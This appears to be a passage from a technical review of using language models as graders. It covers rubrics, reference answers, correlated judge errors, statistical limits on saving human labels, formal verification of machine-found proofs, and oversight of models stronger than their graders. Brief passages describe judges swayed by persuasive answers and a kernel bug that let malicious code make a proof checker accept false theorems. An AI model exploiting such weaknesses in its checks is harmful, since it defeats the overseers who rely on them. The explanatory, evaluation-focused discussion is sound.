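*Compute as Teacher* (2025) uses no outside reference. The model writes a pseudo-reference from its own attempts, then turns it into a rubric. On two of three models, training with these rubrics worked about as well as training with physicians' rubrics. Self-generated references usually did worse than this in tests of correctness. One possible reason is that a model can list much of what HealthBench rewards, such as advising a patient to seek urgent care, more easily than it can recall a specialist fact.

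### Expert-written and model-written rubrics

The two kinds of rubric are much further apart on harder comparisons. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, assembled 1,147 pairs of answers with a human preference for one of them. They favored pairs where the worse answer looks better, for instance because it is longer or neatly formatted. Two annotators wrote a rubric for each task without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their versions. Seven judges then picked the better answer without a rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human one. These are four of the results, in percent:

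| Judge | Human rubric | Own rubric | No rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2 | 59.3 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9 | 54.6 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | 60.4 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4 | 46.7 | 40.2 |

All seven judges were more accurate with human rubrics than with their own, by 22 to 28 points. Stronger judges wrote somewhat better rubrics but gained about as much from the human ones. Generating more criteria didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 48.0% to 46.8% as the number of sampled rubrics rose from 4 to 32. But with only two human criteria, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%, compared with 58.0% with its own rubric.

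One prompt in the set reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human rubric requires the answer to state that the interest rate is missing and ask for it. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic under whatever rate the answer assumes, so the judge preferred an answer that made up a rate of 3%. Across five methods of generating rubrics, the models reproduced only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they wrote matched no human criterion. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that generated rubrics in medicine similarly lacked the detailed clinical criteria of human ones.

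The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, since the researchers selected pairs that mislead judges. Part of the gap also comes from mispredicting people's preferences rather than from missing knowledge. GPT-5.1 can surely state that savings depend on an interest rate, but it failed to predict that people would rather be asked a question than given a calculation based on a guess, though some users might prefer the calculation.

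Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, nearly closed the gap without anyone writing a rubric. GPT-5.4 had scored 60.3% on the same benchmark with its own rubrics, slightly less than the 61.1% it scored with none. The researchers argue that models describe good answers in general, when a useful criterion has to separate two similar answers. They therefore showed a model pairs of answers in which people had preferred one, and had it propose criteria that tell the two apart. The criteria go into a shared bank, and a small network learns which of them matter for which questions. To compare answers A and B to a question x, the system calculates

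F = Σ αᵢ(x) × wᵢ × zᵢ

where zᵢ is positive if criterion i favors A and negative if it favors B, wᵢ is the criterion's general importance, and αᵢ(x) is its relevance to the question. A wins if F is above zero. After each round of training, the researchers collect the pairs that the system gets wrong or barely right, and have the model propose new criteria for those.

With six criteria per question, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8%, compared with 59.0% with its own rubrics and 83.1% with the human ones. Safety questions remained harder, at 83.8% against 92.5%. The human knowledge behind these criteria comes from about 36,600 labeled pairs in the HelpSteer3 dataset. RubricBench took some of its pairs from the same dataset, and although Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, their criteria may reflect the preferences of HelpSteer3's annotators. The result still shows that judges can apply good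 criteria that they would not generate themselves.

### Using one good answer as a guide

Writing a rubric for every question takes a lot of work, and an evaluator may have only one good answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* tests whether one reference is enough when many other answers would be acceptable. Its main prompt, RefEval, describes the reference as effective and factually correct. The judge should check each candidate's facts against the reference, consider how the reference carries out the instruction, and choose the candidate that follows the instruction better. The prompt also discourages content that goes beyond the reference. This restriction could recreate the problem seen with news summaries, where judges treated anything missing from the reference as an error.

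The wording of the instructions mattered as much as the reference. Across 11 open models and five sets of human preferences, the models' judgments matched the human ones an average of 72.3% of the time with a basic prompt and no reference. Adding a reference written by GPT-4o, with little guidance on how to use it, raised this to 74.0%, and RefEval reached 79.1% with the same references. The researchers' own reference-free prompt scored 73.7%, so careful wording helped little without a reference.

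GPT-4o gained very little from its own references, scoring 87.6% with RefEval and 86.8% with the reference-free prompt. Better references helped it more on a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, where its accuracy was 85.4% without a reference, 86.8% with its own, and 88.4% after people corrected some of the references.

The researchers then used RefEval in training. DeepSeek-V3 wrote reference answers to 60,000 instructions for about $40, and two small models learned to imitate them. Each model then wrote five new answers to every instruction, judged all ten pairs itself, and trained on its best and worst answers. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval (AE) and Arena-Hard (AH), where a stronger model compares the answers with GPT-4's.

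| Training | Llama 3 8B, AE | Llama 3 8B, AH | Qwen2.5-7B, AE | Qwen2.5-7B, AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then own verdicts, without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then own verdicts, with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

References added between 2 and 6 points, but most of the gain over imitation came from the models' unaided verdicts. This result looks much better than the flat accuracy in Zhou's self-training experiment, but the measures differ. Zhou checked answers against ground truth, while AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard report another judge's preferences, which could also rise if the model merely became more persuasive. References helped substantially on coding and mathematics, where persuasion is less likely to fully explain the improvement.

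### What goes wrong with a good rubric

Even with human-written rubrics, the judges in RubricBench were wrong on at least 15% of pairs. Some of these pairs were close, but Zhang and colleagues also found judges that identified a failure and ignored it. One rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that an answer lacked it but chose that answer for its better explanation. In another case, both answers met every criterion, and the judge broke the tie with a criterion that was not in the rubric.

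Exam marking is a stricter test, because the judge has to arrive at the right number of points. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 high-school students' answers to 14 mathematics problems. Four judges received the problem, a reference solution with points for each step, and the student's work. They had everything a human marker would have, so missing information can't explain the results.

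| Judge | Exactly matched the expert's score | Off by two points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% |

A second person who marked 50 of the answers with the same rubric matched the first expert's score on 82% of them and was never off by two points. The researchers reviewed 64 of Gemini 3 Pro's large errors. In 26, it misjudged how serious a mistake was, often by giving partial credit that the rubric didn't allow. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic, and the remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation.

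The same judges did better on model-written solutions to the same problems, with Gemini 3 Pro matching the expert's score on 67.6% of them. Mao and colleagues argue that students make more varied and less predictable mistakes than models do. The mix of scores might also explain part of the difference, since Ma and colleagues found that weak models' proofs were easy to grade because about 70% of them deserved zero. Either way, a judge's accuracy on model-written answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on students' answers.

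Rubric judges also share errors, so combining several of them may not help. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave identical criteria to three inexpensive language models and to two judges that return only probabilities, Jev and a similar model from Perplexity. Although the two kinds of judge work very differently, when Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were unrelated. For Perplexity's model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive language models repeated the errors too. Sending uncertain verdicts from Jev or Perplexity's model to a language model saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

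Shared errors were especially clear on criteria with several levels, which mostly name qualities. On all seven sets of such criteria, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On essays by English learners, Jev and two of the language models matched the human score on only 13% to 15% of ratings, while individual raters matched the average of the others 51% of the time. Most of the judges were harsher than the raters. The raters worked from each benchmark's original instructions, while the judges used the researchers' version of the rubric, so some of the difference may come from conventions missing from that version.

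People also disagree about such work. Zubaer and colleagues cite a study in which many markers regraded the same law exams, and the highest and lowest marks for an answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale of 0 to 18. When a rubric is made more precise, it matters who settles the ambiguities. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without using human labels made judges agree more with each other but not with people.

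## Whether model grading removes the need for ground truth or moves it

On hard comparisons, rubrics worked best when their content came from people, either directly or through recorded preferences. Most of the successful methods in earlier sections also relied on something the judge didn't supply. Critics of reference-free grading conclude from this that every method that makes model grading reliable uses outside information at some step. If they are right, model grading still needs ground truth, but a judge changes where it enters and how often someone has to provide it. Krumdick and colleagues hold a version of this view, arguing that an evaluator can trust a judge only if the judge can already answer the question or has a correct reference.

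In this claim, "outside information" means information about which answers are correct that doesn't come from the judge's own opinion. A person's verdict counts, and so does the result of a test that someone wrote. A reference from a stronger model helps a weak judge, but then the evaluator needs a reason to trust the stronger model. The claim would be false if a judge and a set of questions alone could produce reliable grades that the evaluator has good reason to trust.

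### Where the outside information enters

| Method | Outside information | When it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Written reference | An expert's answer | Once per question |
| Model-written reference that a person has checked | The person's verdict on that answer | Once per question |
| Rubric | Facts and priorities from experts, references or preference labels | Once per question or once per task |
| Retrieval | Documents that other people wrote | Each time the judge searches |
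| Program tests | The outputs or rules that the tests require | Once per problem |
| Proof checker | A formal statement of the problem, and the rules of logic | The statement once per problem, the rules once for all problems |
| Labeled calibration set | Verdicts on a sample of answers | Once per combination of judge, answering model and question type |
| Trained judge | Labels on the training examples | Before grading starts |
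| Commit-first grading | None beyond what the judge already knows | Never during grading |

Most rows support the claim, including some that look reference-free in use. A judge that checks proofs reads only the theorem and the proof, but it was trained on labels from a proof checker. A judge that abstains when uncertain needs labeled answers to set its thresholds. The exceptions are commit-first grading and the closely related method of grading with a rubric that a model writes from the question alone.

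The amount of outside information varies a great deal. A written reference helps with only one question, while the rules of logic apply to every proof. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a project in which people supplied so little that it looks like a counterexample. The company had models translate 1,276 statements from a textbook on programming and logic and prove the translations correct. A tool generated the definition of a correct translation for each statement, so nobody had to write one. Models completed 97% of the statements on their own. People then solved six very hard ones in about two days, and models finished the rest. The company estimates that people would have needed almost three years to do the whole task.

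A translation is correct if it means the same as the original, and the originals came from the textbook. The textbook in effect supplied 1,276 references, and the tool's developers supplied one general rule for using them. Model grading therefore moved the need for ground truth rather than removing it, although "moving" leaves out the nearly three years of work saved.

### Commit-first grading

Commit-first grading uses no reference, document or test from anyone else, yet with it Qwen3-4B rejected almost every wrong answer to grade-school mathematics problems.

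One defense of the claim is that outside information entered during training, since people wrote most of the text from which the judge learned mathematics. That is true, but everything a model does depends on its training, so this defense makes the claim almost empty by ruling out any possible counterexample.

A better defense separates grading reliably from knowing that the grades are reliable. Zhou knew that commit-first grading worked on these problems because they came with an answer key. Calculating the bound on the judge's false positive rate also requires the right answers. Gozel needed hidden tests to discover that committing first had made Claude Opus 4.8's grading worse on the duration task. A judge can sometimes grade well with no outside information, so the strong form of the claim is false. The weaker claim, that an evaluator needs outside information to find out whether the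 judge graded well, holds up.

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tried to vet judges as far as possible without expert labels, partly by comparing them with each other. They needed a judge to help choose a small model for coaching dental hygiene students. Five judges, three running locally and two commercial, scored two models' responses to 200 scenarios on seven measures. The researchers looked for missing or constant scores, compared the local judges with the commercial ones, tested for favoritism toward related models, and checked whether the choice of model depended on the judge. They assigned any check that needs ground truth to a program instead of a judge.

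This screening found that some responses had been cut off and that one commercial judge reported made-up content where no other judge did. Two of the local judges passed because, on six of the seven measures, their agreement with the commercial judges was statistically indistinguishable from the commercial judges' agreement with each other.

Yet none of this shows that any of the judges is accurate, as DeShong and colleagues point out, because judges with the same bias also agree. They therefore propose a final stage, which they haven't yet carried out, in which experts would grade the responses without seeing the judges' scores. A judge would pass if it agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Expert grading is still needed after screening, which only reduces the number of judges to test.

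### How many labels a judge can save

An evaluator who needs some human labels anyway could collect a few and have a judge model grade the rest. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) derives how many labels this can save.

Suppose people grade n of a model's answers, and a judge grades the same n answers plus N others. Let s be an answer's true score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and t the judge's verdict on the same scale. A method called prediction-powered inference estimates the model's accuracy as

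estimate = average of t on the N answers + average of (s − t) on the n answers

For example, suppose a judge accepts 68% of 10,000 answers. In a separate sample of 300 answers, people grade 81% as correct and the judge accepts 70%. The judge's acceptance rate is 11 points too low on this sample, so the estimated share of correct answers among the 10,000 is 68 + 11 = 79%. Unlike the earlier correction, this one doesn't require separate estimates of the judge's two error rates.

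The correction removes the judge's bias on average, but it adds random error because the human sample is small. The variance of the estimate is

variance = Var(t) / N + Var(s − t) / n

Judge verdicts are cheap, so N can be large enough that the first term almost disappears. The second term shrinks only if people label more answers. If the judge makes many mistakes, Var(s − t) can exceed Var(s), the variance of the true scores. The evaluator would then do better to ignore the judge and average the human labels.

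A refined version avoids this by taking a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain human average. With the best weight and unlimited judge verdicts,

variance = (1 − ρ²) × Var(s) / n

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Human labels alone would give Var(s) / n, so the judge saves a share ρ² of the labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better if it uses only the scores and ignores the content of the questions.

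Their main theorem says that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. The reason is easiest to see by counting mistakes. The judge's mistakes are the wrong answers it accepts and the correct answers it rejects. The model's mistakes are all the wrong answers, whether the judge accepts or rejects them. If the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, then

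wrong accepted + correct rejected ≥ wrong accepted + wrong rejected

and so

correct rejected ≥ wrong rejected

At least half of the judge's rejections are therefore mistaken. Now let w be the share of answers that are wrong, r the share that the judge rejects, h the share of its rejections that are right, and c the share of wrong answers that it catches. The squared correlation can be written as

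ρ² = (h − w) / (1 − w) × (c − r) / (1 − r)

Since h is at most 0.5, the first fraction is at most 0.5. The second is at most 1 because c is at most 1. If the judge rejects wrong answers more often than correct ones, both fractions are positive and their product is at most 0.5, so using the judge can save at most half of the labels.

A numerical example shows how much less than half the saving can be. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and an evaluator wants to measure this with a standard error of two percentage points. With human labels alone, this takes 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.02² = 400 labels. Now add a judge that gives the right verdict on 80% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it rejects 16 correct ones and 16 wrong ones, so h is 0.5, w is 0.2, c is 0.8 and r is 0.32:

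ρ² = 0.3 / 0.8 × 0.48 / 0.68 ≈ 0.26

The table compares the number of human labels needed under different methods, with unlimited judge verdicts.

| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 400 |
| This judge, simple correction | 464 |
| This judge, best weight | 294 |
| Best possible judge with 80% agreement, best weight | 250 |
| Judge that is right on 95% of both kinds of answer, best weight | 107 |

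The best possible judge with 80% agreement rejects all 20 wrong answers but also rejects 20 correct ones. The judge in the last row is more accurate than the model it grades, so the theorem doesn't limit it, and it saves 73% of the labels. If the same judge graded a model that is right 97% of the time, it would make more mistakes than the model and save only 33% of the labels. A judge saves fewer labels as the models it grades improve, even if its own error rates stay the same.

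The theorem assumes that the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right. It also assumes that the human labels are correct and come from a random sample of the answers. The method must be unbiased for every model, so the evaluator can't assume that a judge's errors on one model will carry over to the next. Comparing the judge's agreement with the model's accuracy makes the most sense when judging is about as hard as answering. If the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, the ceiling rises in proportion, so half as many mistakes would allow up to a fourfold reduction in labels.

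Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible savings in ground-truth labels on real benchmarks. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3 70B as the judge, the savings were below half, often far below, except when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, they were below half for all six models. Using the probability that a judge assigned to an answer, instead of a plain verdict, increased the savings somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, they slightly exceeded half for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models an evaluator uses.

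High agreement with the ground truth doesn't guarantee that a judge reduces the number of ground-truth labels needed. If a model is right 97% of the time and a judge accepts a random 97% of its answers, the judge's verdicts match the truth about 94% of the time but save no labels.

The theorem usually doesn't apply to a judge with a good reference, because it can be far more accurate than the model it grades. A judge can also be that accurate when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or when it was trained on plenty of labeled examples. But references and training labels are also outside information, so two of these three cases bring in ground truth at another step.

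### Why moving the work can still be a large saving

Supporters of model grading can accept all of this and reply that its purpose is to move the work. Their best example is the finance benchmark. Experts spent about an hour on each of its 160 questions and the accompanying reference, or roughly 160 hours in total. A judge can then use the references to grade any number of later models.

Hand grading has to be repeated for every new model. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, three experts graded each of the 960 finance answers from six models, which took 2,880 annotations, or 480 per model. The researchers say they chose a varied set of models over the newest ones because adding models would have required new rounds of annotation.

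The time per annotation isn't reported. If it was ten minutes, grading by hand with three experts per answer would take 80 hours for each model and 1,600 for 20 models. With one expert per answer, it would take about 27 and 533 hours. The 160 hours of preparation aren't extra work created by the judge, since hand grading needs the same questions and the experts used the references too. The judge saves nearly all the time spent grading each new model, except what the evaluator spends checking a sample of its verdicts.

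Evaluators may also be able to spend less on references by checking a model's answers instead of writing their own. Reading a solution is often quicker than writing one, though Krumdick and colleagues didn't time the two. The saving depends on the task. A tax expert can quickly confirm that a solution applied the right rule, but confirming a count of overdue invoices means counting them again. A person reading a fluent solution can also miss a mistake they wouldn't have made themselves. Krumdick and colleagues warn that a judge's bias toward its own answers can grow when it uses references it wrote, even if those references are verified.

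The saving also shrinks when questions are useful only briefly. Once every leading model can answer the finance questions, their references are no longer much use for comparing those models, and someone has to write harder questions with new references. Companies that monitor customer conversations have a bigger problem, because each question is new and a reference would cover only one conversation. They can label a random sample and apply the correction above, but if the judge is no more accurate than the system it monitors, using the judge will at most halve the number of labels they need.

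### Problems whose answers nobody knows

Someone has to know the answer to write a reference, so open problems in mathematics can't have one. One of the most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, which says that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that no person could read it all.

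Nobody needed to. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. As a function, it resembles a reference-free judge:

check(statement, proof) → valid or invalid

However, the kernel isn't a language model, and its verdict doesn't depend on how convincing an argument looks. It can also check a proof without being able to find one, whereas in language model judges the two abilities tend to go together.

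A valid result means that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but it doesn't show that the statement matches what people intended. Suppose someone formalizes Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but leaves out "greater than 2". A model could disprove that version by showing that 2 isn't the sum of two primes. The kernel would correctly accept the disproof, but the original conjecture would still be open.

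The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore confirmed four things about the Riemann proof:

| What they had to confirm | How they confirmed it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had examined it |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file |
| The code proves exactly that statement | Two independent tools compared the theorem in the code with the statement |
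| The proof is valid | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it |

Programs can handle the last three checks, but people have to do the first, which was easy in this case. The statement is in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* notes that it fits on one line and that Alpöge didn't write it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis the year before, so nobody could have worded it to suit this proof. The same project proved an established theorem about prime numbers, which is some further evidence that its definitions are correct.

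People also have to trust the checkers. In July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed a bug that could have let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* describes a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another well-known open problem, that exploited a kernel bug. A second, independent checker also accepted the disproof. Independent checkers can therefore fail together, much as panels of judges do, although developers can fix a bug once they find it.

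To guard against this, the communities ran the checkers on an exported copy of the Riemann proof, where malicious code in the original files couldn't affect them. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs, assuming only set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. Together with the other checkers, that leaves very little doubt.

In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, with a Lean version, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that the proof is logically flawless but that mathematicians are debating whether it answers the original question. A checker can't resolve that debate, because it concerns what the original question means.

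A checked proof also doesn't give anyone an understanding of why the theorem is true. The mathematician James Maynard observed that no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. Deciding whether the hypothesis is true doesn't require that understanding.

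### Overseeing models that surpass their graders

The Riemann proof shows that people can reliably grade work far beyond their own ability. The experts could grade the 17-million-line proof because they had to understand only the one-line statement of the problem.

Few tasks divide this neatly into a formal statement of correctness and a check that a program can run. Nobody has a formal statement of what makes a treatment plan safe for a particular patient. A solar cell's efficiency has to be measured, because logic alone can't establish it. Software is somewhere in between, because a program can prove that code meets a specification, but people have to notice if the specification omits something important.

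On tasks without such a test, human verdicts usually serve as the ground truth, and they become less reliable as models overtake the people who give them. Dorner and colleagues point out that their theorem applies to any imperfect grader, including crowdworkers. If an expert panel is less accurate than the model, the theorem applies to its verdicts as it does to a weak judge's. The correction method assumes the evaluator has at least a few labels that are certainly right. If nobody can provide any, n is zero and the method cannot correct the judge.

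An evaluator could measure the judge's error rates on easier questions, where experts still know the answers, and hope they stay the same on harder ones. The finance experiment gives reason to doubt this, since judges did much worse on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Sometimes the evaluator can wait for events to provide the ground truth, as when a forecast comes true or an experiment fails, but that may be too late for whoever had to act on the answer.

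Dorner and colleagues prove that relying on a weaker grader can reverse a ranking, not just add noise. Suppose the answer key for 100 yes-or-no questions comes from a grader that gets 80 of them right. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and Model B gets the same 80 plus 10 more, so their true scores are 85 and 90. The key marks a model wrong whenever it corrects one of the grader's mistakes and right whenever it repeats one, so Model A scores 95 and Model B scores 90.

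Real models don't improve on each other so neatly. When the researchers graded ten leading models on MMLU using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key, the ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed. Still, training a model on grades like these would teach it to repeat the grader's mistakes. Where the task allows, an evaluator can avoid this by asking the model for something easier to check than a bare answer, such as a Lean proof or a program that must pass tests.
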